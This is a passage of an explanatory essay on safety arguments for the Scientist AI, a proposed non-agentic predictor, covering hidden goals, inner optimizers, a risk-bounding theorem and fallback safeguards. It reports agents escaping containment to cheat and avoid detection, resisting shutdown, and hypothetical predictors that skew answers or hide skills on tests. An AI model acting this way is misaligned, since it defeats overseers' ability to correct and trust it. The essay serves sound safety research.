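# Safety arguments for non-agentic AI: relying on goal-freeness alone or adding fallbacks

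## What is a non-agentic AI, and what must a safety argument for one show?

A non-agentic AI predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. The best-developed proposal is the Scientist AI, designed by LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so the debate about the Scientist AI's safety is still mostly about its design and training method.

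Non-agentic AI is a proposed response to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach goals. In incidents during 2026, agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such behaviour to how companies train these systems. He points out that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to resist shutdown even though nobody asked it to. A system without goals would have no such reason. But someone has to show that the trained system has no goals, and decide what protects people if it does. Some safety arguments rely entirely on the absence of goals, while others add fallbacks, which are protections that should work even if the system has goals.

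### Predictors and agents

The Scientist AI is built around a predictor, an AI that estimates how probable a statement is, given a context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the predictor returns 0.05. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the output as Q(y | x), where y is the statement and x is the context. If x included a storm warning from the night before, the probability should go up. The same format works for harder questions. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, mention whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a drug will treat a lung disease.

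The language models behind chatbots also compute probabilities, but of the next piece of text. A very likely continuation can still be false, because people write many false things. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite most of its training data as records of who claimed what, and have the predictor infer whether each claim is true.

An agent picks its outputs for their effects. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the textbook definition in decision theory, under which a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses whatever furthers those preferences. A chess engine qualifies because it plays as though it prefers winning to losing.

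You can't tell from the format of an answer whether it came from a predictor or an agent. Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a candidate is to win an election and prints the reply. A predictor returns 0.48 because the evidence supports it. An agent that prefers the candidate's defeat might return 0.35 if the lower number would keep some supporters from voting.

A non-agentic predictor may still need detailed knowledge of agents. It can estimate how likely a fraudster is to lie without lying itself, and what would happen if someone published its forecast. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as non-agentic if the effects of publishing its forecast play no part in selecting that forecast. Goal-freeness is the claim that the trained predictor does not choose its outputs to bring about outcomes it prefers. "Prefers" here describes a pattern in behaviour. Bengio compares it to saying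 that a plant seeks sunlight, which does not imply that the plant is conscious.

A system trained only to predict might still end up with a goal. The goals of current models plausibly come from imitating text that people wrote for their own purposes, and from rewards for answers that raters like. LawZero's design tries to remove both sources. But training selects a network for how well its predictions fit the data, and many different networks can fit about equally well. One of them might contain an inner optimizer, a search process inside the network that pursues its own end and predicts accurately because doing so serves that end during training. Such a network would have a hidden goal, one that training produced without anyone specifying it and that the outputs may not reveal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes a less exotic possibility,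 that an AI that maximised its long-run accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal predictor has coherent goals, so the difficulty lies in the training that leads from one to the other. Bengio and colleagues answer with a theorem that, under stated assumptions, bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor.

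### What a safety argument contains

A safety argument is a structured case, from evidence to conclusion, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long had to justify their systems in writing before anyone may run them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this practice to AI. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Good test results aren't enough by themselves, because someone still has to explain why they imply that the harm won't happen.

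A safety argument must first specify the harm, for instance "an event that kills a thousand or more people, which the predictor brought about in pursuit of a hidden goal". It must also define the deployment by stating who may ask questions, what happens to the answers, and how long the deployment lasts. The risk budget is the highest probability of the specified harm that the decision-makers accept over the whole deployment. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative threshold of one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which gives a budget of about one in a million over ten years. The argument's premises are claims that together imply that the risk stays within the budget. Each premise needs supporting evidence, which could be a test result, a mathematical proof or expert judgement.

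The scope of a safety argument depends on which harm it names. Bengio and colleagues restrict theirs to harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. They leave out deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee in its announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A perfectly goal-free predictor could still tell a poisoner whether a recipe works, so an argument that a deployment is safe overall has to address such misuse separately.

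### Doubt about a claim and the failure rate of a device

A probability in a safety argument can mean an assessor's confidence or a device's success rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A trained system either is goal-free or is not, so a probability of 0.99 that it is goal-free expresses how sure an assessor is. A guardrail withholds an output when the output's estimated contribution to harm reaches a threshold, and it may work on most occasions and fail on a few. A probability of 0.99 for the guardrail means that it catches 99 of every 100 harmful outputs.

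Both kinds can occur in one sentence. "The guardrail misses at most one harmful output in 10,000" contains a rate, and an assessor may be more or less confident that the sentence is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to the track record of a weather forecaster. If it is sunny on 19 out of 20 days for which she forecast sun, her forecasts deserve 95% confidence, whatever she forecasts.

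The distinction has consequences once a system runs many times. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, work them out for aircraft software. Let p be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and let f be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one use. Then, if the uses are independent,

P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

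The first term does not depend on n. Take a program with p = 0.99 and f = 0.001. Its chance of failing on a single use is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Now take a second program that certainly has faults and fails once in every 100,000 uses on average. On one use nobody could choose between them, but over a long deployment they come apart completely:

| Number of uses | Chance of no failure: probably fault-free program | Chance of no failure: program with a steady failure rate |
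|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 0.00005 |

An advantage of arguing from goal-freeness is that doubt about it counts only once, however many queries people send (middle column), whereas the risk of a guardrail failing adds up with use (right-hand column). But the remaining 1% doubt is ten thousand times larger than a budget of one in a million. The assumption that uses are independent also fits aircraft software better than an AI with a hidden goal, which might behave well on a million harmless queries and badly on a single consequential one.

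We can read even the probability of goal-freeness as a frequency. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest imagining all the programs a development process might have produced and asking what share of them is flawed. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues similarly concerns the share of possible training outcomes that are dangerous. But people deploy one predictor, which either has a harmful goal or doesn't.

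### "And", "or" and the duality between them

Premises can support a conclusion together or separately. In a conjunctive argument the conclusion needs every one of the premises. In a disjunctive argument it follows from any one of several legs. With two claims, the possibilities look like this:

| The predictor is goal-free | The fallback works | "And": both claims hold | "Or": at least one claim holds |
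|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

One false claim sinks the "and" argument, while the "or" argument survives unless both are false. (The four rows needn't be equally likely, so nobody can read probabilities off the table.)

When a safety argument depends on several claims all being true, each claim needs more confidence than the argument as a whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a published argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of them necessary. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They add that confidence might be higher where several diverse arguments support the same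 claim.

The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has an "or" structure. Littlewood and Rushby describe two systems that watch the reactor, either of which can shut it down. The primary one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. Even if each system fails only once in 1,000 demands, the two can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million, because experiments with independently written software show that some situations are harder than others and tend to defeat both versions.

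"And" and "or" trade places when one moves from the harm to its prevention. Suppose the named harm can only happen if three conditions hold together:

- A: the predictor has a harmful hidden goal.
- B: someone acts on its answers.
- C: the distorted answers get past the guardrail.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, all at once. If a harm requires all three conditions, ruling out any one of them prevents it. They therefore argue that removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control.

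The law also applies in the other direction, where it makes preventing harm more difficult. If either a hidden goal or a malicious user could lead to the harm on its own, preventing it means ruling out both. Real safety arguments usually contain both patterns, because the defender has to block every route to harm (an "and") but can block each route by ruling out any one of its conditions (an "or").

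A fallback deserves only as much trust as the claims that it removes its condition and that the harm cannot happen without that condition. For example, if a program carries out the predictor's answers automatically, condition B as written is not necessary for the harm, and keeping people from acting on the answers does not prevent the harm.

LawZero's design aims mainly at condition A. A predictor with a hidden goal can return the same numbers as a goal-free one on every query that testers try, so accurate answers alone cannot show that a predictor is goal-free. Testers also cannot be sure that a model will treat a test like real use. Researchers at LawZero found that language models can detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity, including one that mimics a common training technique. This ability might let a model distinguish training from deployment.

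## When does the whole argument depend on the AI having no goals?

Tests of a predictor's answers can't settle whether it has goals, so LawZero bases its argument on how it would train the predictor. Its main argument is a theorem that limits how often training produces a dangerous predictor. The proof is only three lines long, so nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the premises. Several premises must all be true, and the support for two of them consists mostly of reasons to think that training doesn't create goals.

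### From training data to a bound

LawZero calls its rewritten training data contextualised. Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proved statement. Everything else is a communication act, which reports that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record establishes only that the Society made this claim in 2025, and the truth of the claim is a separate, unobserved variable. LawZero hopes the predictor will learn to explain the goals in human writing without copying them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm.

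The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, which is the set of probabilities one gets by starting with a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and updating it on the n records in the dataset. A loss function J measures how far a predictor's answers are from Pₙ and is zero only if they agree on every query.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning no part of it may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The dataset stays fixed during a training run. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the network based on how well they did after release, but they may add what happened after release to the dataset for a later run.

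The formal version of this requirement uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a line, and the probability that it moves right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between ¼ and ¾. Any announcement in that range is then accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter without ever making an error. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures symmetrically. If it favours right by some amount at position −3, it must favour left by the same amount at +3. It therefore can't steer the counter to +5 from both positions, because that would require favouring right at each. It can still steer the counter to 0, because favouring the middle from both sides is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They require symmetry of the training process rather than of every predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided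 errors anyway, and they add that observing a system's answers is a poor way to certify it.

After training, the guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities of a harmful event H, one for the case where the answer goes out and one for the case where the system returns no prediction. It compares them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

increase = log-odds(H | release the answer) − log-odds(H | release nothing)

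If the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work and a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, which means that releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. Both harm estimates come from the predictor whose answers the guardrail is checking, so a fault in the predictor can affect both the answers and the check on them.

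A trained predictor Q is dangerous if it fails a similar comparison over a whole deployment. The comparison is between letting Q, behind its guardrail, respond to every query that arrives and never answering anything. Q fails if responding raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe. The probabilities come from Pₙ, so a predictor can't pass just by underestimating harm. But the calculation leaves out any hazard that Pₙ misses because the data don't reveal it. A_safe also limits only the relative increase in the odds, so anyone with an absolute limit on risk has to know the baseline too. If A_safe allows the odds to double, a harm with a baseline chance of one in a million may rise to two in a million, and one with a baseline of 10% may rise to 18%.

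Now sort all possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of J. The theorem needs two more quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share, in any band and at any step.

Then at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

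This holds because, in any band, the share of dangerous predictors during training is at most C_bad times the share at the start, and the share at the start is at most R_shell. So the share in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands, however training moves predictors between them. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

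### How small are the two numbers?

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument relies on reasons to think both are small. In their main example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to the mental health of many initially healthy users. Causing H would probably take a long period of gradual influence, in which the guardrail approves one bad reply after another. Suppose it takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, and 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

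Bengio and colleagues warn that this is only a heuristic. The 1% is an illustrative value, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and R_shell is the share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. This warning matters because errors in a neural network can have a common source. Suppose one network in a million in some band has a defect that makes it underrate harm in every conversation about mental health. That network makes all 10,000 errors, so R_shell is at least one in a million, even though multiplying the individual probabilities gave 10^−20,000. A hidden goal would also be a common source of errors.

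An appendix replaces the independence heuristic with a geometrical argument. It treats a predictor's deviations from Pₙ as an arrow with one coordinate for each query. Predictors in the same loss band have arrows of similar length, but a dangerous predictor's arrow has an unusually large share of its squared length in the few coordinates that matter for H. If 100 of 10,000 coordinates matter, an arrow that points in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 100, and the chance that it has 5% or more is below 10^−53. Real networks don't make errors in random directions, though. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate can fail if the harmful deviations line up with directions in which predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss.

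Belrose, an AI researcher, raised a related problem in response to the argument that training could well produce scheming AI because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. Belrose objected that counting goals this way relies on a principle of indifference, which treats the possibilities as equally likely, and that the principle is invalid. Belrose was not discussing the 2026 theorem, but the objection applies to any direct inference from "dangerous predictors are rare" to "training is unlikely to produce one". The theorem doesn't rely on that inference, since R_shell refers to the actual distribution of starting weights and C_bad allows for whatever training does afterwards. The claim that both numbers are small is more vulnerable, because it relies on an idealised picture of how predictors spread out within a band.

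Experiments could refute a proposed value of R_shell. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one predictor in a million is dangerous, testers would need to sample about three million and find no dangerous ones, and their tests would have to detect any dangerous predictor in the sample. Untrained networks take little compute to sample, but almost all of them predict badly, and the important bands contain networks that predict well.

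### What has to be true

The step from the theorem to a safe deployment needs four premises:

- **N (neutral target):** the prior and the dataset do not themselves steer Pₙ towards harm, and Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards.
- **S (sparsity):** dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band at the start, so R_shell is small.
- **E (limited enrichment):** training does not multiply their share by much, so C_bad is small.
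- **G (guardrail adequacy):** if Pₙ itself were behind the guardrail, the whole deployment would stay within A_safe.

The argument is conjunctive:

N and S and E and G → a harmful deployment is very unlikely

Consequence-invariance is missing from the list because it is the main reason to believe E. One could split the premises more finely, or add a premise that the designers have named the right harm. The argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large errors.

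G doesn't follow from the guardrail rule, because each release can raise the log-odds of H by slightly less than α, and these increases can accumulate. With α = 0.01, a thousand releases could raise the log-odds by nearly 10 if the increases add up, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A baseline chance of one in a billion would become about one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment must show how the local and total increases relate, and they suggest a running risk budget as one way to control the total. If G is false, S is probably false too. Predictors very close to Pₙ would behave much like it, so the band with the lowest loss could consist mostly of dangerous predictors.

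### Where goals come in

None of the four premises mentions the predictor's goals. The theorem treats a predictor with harmful blind spots the same as one with a hidden goal, and it doesn't count a predictor as dangerous if its hidden goal never raises the chance of H. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio instead made the claim about agency itself, arguing that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. An advantage of the 2026 version is that it can be stated without defining or detecting agency.

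The support for S and E, however, consists of reasons to expect that goals won't arise. For S, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that having a persistent goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is unlikely to make by chance. The case for E is that training never rewards outcomes, so nothing guides it towards predictors whose errors work together. But if training did produce a predictor that pursues a harmful outcome, that predictor would skew its answers wherever doing so helped. The coordination that made danger seem so improbable would then follow from that one goal.

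Training favours accurate networks, and networks that run an internal search (inner optimizers) may be more accurate than others. If so, training would move from loss bands with few inner optimizers to bands with many. In the theorem, the problem would show up in R_shell, as a high share of dangerous predictors among the accurate ones. C_bad would not capture it, because C_bad compares predictors only within a loss band. Consequence-invariance gives no direct protection against that high share, because training would be rewarding only accuracy.

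The theorem has been public only since July 2026, and Bengio and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections published so far, including this one. They reply that an inner optimizer would still have to misjudge harm in a structured way on many safety-critical queries, and that such patterns are rare at any level of loss. They also require training to give safety-related queries a minimum weight, so that these errors raise the loss. The loss is an average, so it rises more when the plan needs more errors. A predictor that is badly wrong on one query in a million and right on all the others would usually have almost the same loss as a perfect one. The reply is therefore more convincing for slow harms like the chatbot's than for harms where a few well-timed answers would be enough.

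Another objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned internally. Part of the answer is the Explainer, a component that writes out the statements a prediction relies on so that people can inspect them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make hidden preferences harder to conceal, but Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network cannot put into words might never appear there. An inner optimizer could also give sensible explanations while steering the critical outputs. For this case, Bengio and colleagues refer back to the theorem, so the argument depends entirely on S and E.

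In its introduction for general readers, LawZero concludes that the training it proposes "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports only the conditional claim in its announcement. Someone who doubts that this kind of training avoids giving the AI goals has little reason to accept S or E.

### The result in the limit

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result in an appendix as a fallback for readers who don't accept E. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach Pₙ, so its risk approaches the risk of Pₙ, which G keeps within A_safe. This route doesn't use S or E. In their place it needs accuracy (A), the premise that training really does converge to Pₙ on the queries that people ask. The combined structure is:

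N and G and ((S and E) or A) → a harmful deployment is very unlikely

Suppose someone has 95% confidence in each of the five premises, and the premises are independent. The main argument alone gives 81% confidence in the conclusion. Adding the second route raises this to 90%, and even certainty about A would barely raise it further, because both routes need N and G.

Even this calculation makes the appendix's argument look stronger than it is. The appendix's conclusion is about the limit of training, but people deploy predictors after finite training. Knowing the limit isn't enough to determine when the risk has become acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues wrote the main theorem to cover the period before convergence. Under the convergence they assume, the share of queries with noticeably wrong answers shrinks towards zero, but at any stage some rare queries may still get overconfident answers.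 A predictor with a hidden goal might differ from Pₙ only on those queries.

The appendix is also not a fallback that would work even if the predictor had a harmful goal. A predictor that gave exactly the same answers as Pₙ would do no more harm than Pₙ, whatever went on inside it, but nobody can check every answer a real predictor gives. A is therefore credible on the decisive queries only if the predictor has no goal that would make its answers to them differ from Pₙ's. Because a hidden goal can defeat A along with S and E, the five premises are far from independent, and the appendix adds less than nine percentage points.

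### How doubts add up

The 81% figure for the main argument is 0.95⁴, which assumes that the four premises are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, 4 × 5% = 20%, so confidence in all four together is at least 80%. It can be as high as 95% if all four would fail in the same circumstances. Shared causes of failure therefore don't weaken an argument that needs every premise to be true, although they can make fallbacks, of which only one has to work, nearly worthless.

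Suppose now that the four premises imply a chance of harm of one in a billion. That is not the overall risk, because it ignores the possibility that a premise is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe this problem for scientific risk assessment in general. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

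A report that argues a risk is tiny gives only the first factor, P(X | argument sound). In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

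Flaws at that rate are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion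 per year, but it needed further assumptions that could also be wrong.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. A physicist had put the odds that it would cause a black-hole disaster below 10^−40. A number that small is no guide to the actual risk, because the chance that the number is wrong is far larger. The same is true of the 10^−20,000 in the chatbot example, and Bengio and colleagues do not rely on it.

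Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty should raise a risk estimate that is close to zero, because such an estimate has almost no room to fall and nearly any correction will increase it. They add that even if there were a 90% chance that their own reasoning is mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Calculation is the smallest worry for the 2026 theorem, whose proof is short enough to check by hand. The main doubt is about the model, particularly whether a real network's errors are as uncoordinated as the case for S assumes. With 81% confidence in the four premises and a 1% chance of the specified harm if any of them fails, the second term of the formula is 0.19 × 0.01, or roughly one in 500. Reducing C_bad × R_shell would not change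 that term. To meet a budget of one in a million, the chance of harm given a failed premise would have to be about five in a million or less. Ord and colleagues call this kind of probability the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and they think assigning it a low value without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

A fallback argument can support a safety case if it doesn't share the main argument's weak premise. Ord and colleagues find one in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. Several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth's survival under cosmic rays would be evidence that they are harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that they grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The argument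 from the stars still works if the theory of black-hole decay is wrong. Similarly, a fallback argument for a predictor would have to work even if the predictor had a harmful goal.

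## What makes a fallback sufficient on its own?

In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a second line of protection for their Scientist AI. They divided agency into three "pillars" and restricted two of them, so that if one restriction failed, the other could make up for it. Whether this works depends on what must be true of the predictor for each restriction to hold.

### The three pillars

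- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
- **Affordances** are the ways of affecting the world that are open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, because they may be very intelligent but cannot act.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar (intelligence, goal-directedness or affordances) is enough to deal with most loss-of-control risks. A Scientist AI needs intelligence to be useful, so they rely on training to keep out goal-directedness and also restrict affordances. They regard this redundancy as essential, particularly because agency comes in degrees.

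But if agency comes in degrees, the argument from removal becomes weaker, because reducing a necessary condition may not prevent the harm. A predictor in use always has some affordances, because people act on its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that even an AI on an isolated computer can affect the world through its human operators. Anyone who relies on limited affordances therefore has to show that the remaining ones are too weak to cause the specified harm.

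### Three tests

An argument with a fallback is a proof by cases. Either the predictor has no harmful goal, and goal-freeness establishes safety, or it has one, and the fallback must establish safety from there. This gives three tests for a fallback leg, the part of the argument that should still work in the bad case:

1. **The goal test:** does safety still follow if the predictor has a harmful goal?
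2. **The evidence test:** can we trust the evidence for the fallback under that same assumption?
3. **The scope test:** does the fallback cover the same harms as the argument from goal-freeness?

The goal test also appears in the probability calculus. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give this rule for two claims of which at least one must be true:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

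Let A be the claim that the fallback works and B the claim that the predictor is goal-free. The rule uses the fallback's chance of working when the predictor is not goal-free. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the predictor is goal-free, and the fallback works with every goal-free predictor and no others. The assessor can then correctly give the fallback a 99% chance of working. But P(A | not B) is zero, so P(A or B) is 99%, the same as without the fallback.

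When Clymer and colleagues assess restrictions on an AI, they assume that it will use its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. This may be too pessimistic for a predictor, since a goal that arose by accident in training could be weak or inconsistent. However, an argument that relied on the goal being weak would need evidence about a goal that nobody has been able to observe.

For the evidence test, it helps to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they describe compares how likely the evidence e is in each case:

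weight = [P(e | claim true) − P(e | claim false)] / [P(e | claim true) + P(e | claim false)]

Evidence has a weight of zero if it is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the predictor can't tell which steps of a cyberattack would work, and the evidence is a low score on a test of that skill. If predictors without the skill score low 95% of the time and predictors with it score low only 5% of the time, the weight is 0.9. Those figures assume the predictor answers as well as it can. If a predictor with a harmful goal would hide its skill 90% of the time, the weight falls to about 0.03, and the low score is almost no evidence that the predictor lacks the skill.

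The scope test matters because a fallback often covers a different set of harms from the argument it supports. The 2026 argument by Bengio and colleagues excludes misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial queries, and deployments in which several predictors interact. An escape over the internet and the slow manipulation of users can both fall within its scope. Cutting the network connection could protect people from an escape but not from manipulation, so the safety argument for manipulation would still depend entirely on goal-freeness.

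A fallback can also cover risks that the goal-freeness argument doesn't. A filter that blocks recipes for toxins may stop a human poisoner as well as a predictor with a hidden goal. Goal-freeness doesn't prevent misuse, so the safety argument relies on the filter alone against the poisoner. The arguments for goal-freeness and for the fallback should also cover the same users and the same period. Evidence that a fallback works for 20 researchers over a month doesn't show that it would work in a public release.

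A measure that fails one of these tests may still make harm less likely and be worth keeping. But it can't support the safety argument on its own if the system turns out to have goals.

### The Scientist AI's limit on affordances

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say their design minimises affordances because the predictor has no freedom over its output, which must be the best possible estimate of a probability. In the earlier election example, the predictor would have to output 0.48, whatever the effect on voters.

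The designers also consider questions that have more than one correct answer, since a hidden agent could choose among them. One source of such questions is a contradictory context. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

If x is impossible, the probability of an outcome given x becomes 0/0, and any answer fits. Self-fulfilling forecasts also allow more than one answer. If forecasting that a bank will fail would start a run on it, and forecasting that it will survive would reassure its customers, either forecast could be accurate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose excluding contradictory questions and asking what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, code outside the predictor chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit.

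These measures take freedom away from a predictor that returns its best estimate. But if the predictor has a harmful goal, nothing in them makes it answer 0.48 rather than 0.35. The supposed limit describes how an honest predictor behaves, and honesty is exactly what is in doubt. Let G be goal-freeness and X everything else the limit requires, such as a question with only one right answer. Since the limit holds only if both G and X are true, adding it as a second leg gives

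G or (G and X) = G

This limit fails the goal test because it leaves the argument no stronger than before. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will only approximate the ideal answer, and they treat the resulting errors as a research problem. The existence of a single right answer is still a reason to expect goal-freeness, because it leaves training less opportunity to favour one influence on the world over another.

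The 2025 design includes two other restrictions. One is to tell the predictor, within the question, that its answer will have no effect. This only works if the predictor reasons honestly about the imaginary situation, so it has the same flaw. The other is to give the predictor no memory, so that every query goes to a fresh copy. Software outside the network can enforce this regardless of any goals the predictor has, but that doesn't guarantee safety. A goal stored in the network's weights would be present in every copy, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question.

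### A cap enforced from outside

Suppose engineers place a separate chip between the predictor and its users. The chip rounds each answer to the nearest tenth, passes on at most 100 answers a day and discards everything else. A predictor with a harmful goal can still choose which of the permitted numbers to send, but it can't send users text or more than 100 answers a day.

Such a cap does well on the evidence test. Engineers can inspect the chip and feed it random or malicious inputs without running the predictor, so the results don't depend on the predictor's honesty. They must also make sure that the predictor can't alter the chip. If they used the predictor to write or check the chip's code, they would be relying on its honesty again.

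The goal test is harder to pass, because the cap must hold and the specified harm must also be impossible within it. A predictor that prefers the candidate's defeat could still return 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the newspaper could still print it. The cap is therefore more promising against harms that require a lot of information, such as leaking a detailed weapon design, than against harms that one well-chosen number could cause.

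The 2025 design contains the beginnings of such a cap. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also restrict the predictor's actions to returning probabilities, and a few lines of separate code could enforce that format. The restriction would then actually limit the predictor's affordances, but it would not ensure that the probabilities are honest.

### Evidence legs and fallback legs

Giving an argument a second line of support doesn't necessarily give it a fallback. Consider two versions of a small safety argument.

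Version 1:

- The deployment is safe because the predictor is goal-free.
  - Tests of its answers found no sign of a goal.
  - An inspection of its internal activity found no sign of a goal.

Version 2:

- The deployment is safe because at least one of these claims is true:
  - The predictor is goal-free, as tests of its answers indicate.
  - The cap prevents the specified harm, as tests of the cap indicate.

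Both versions would have two branches on a diagram. In version 1, the branches are evidence legs, meaning separate lines of evidence for the same claim. They can make goal-freeness more credible, and the inspection may catch a goal that the tests missed. But if the predictor has a hidden goal anyway, version 1 has nothing to support its conclusion, while version 2 still has the cap.

The literature on safety cases has not always separated these structures. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) distinguishes complementary arguments from alternative ones. In a complementary argument, each support covers part of the claim, as when a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. In an alternative argument, each support backs the claim independently. The paper's example is a system that is fit for use because tests went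 well and because someone formally verified it, proving mathematically that it meets its specification. The tests and the proof are two evidence legs in the terms used here.

For alternative arguments, Guiochet and colleagues calculate

confidence in the claim = 1 − (1 − p × b)(1 − q × c)

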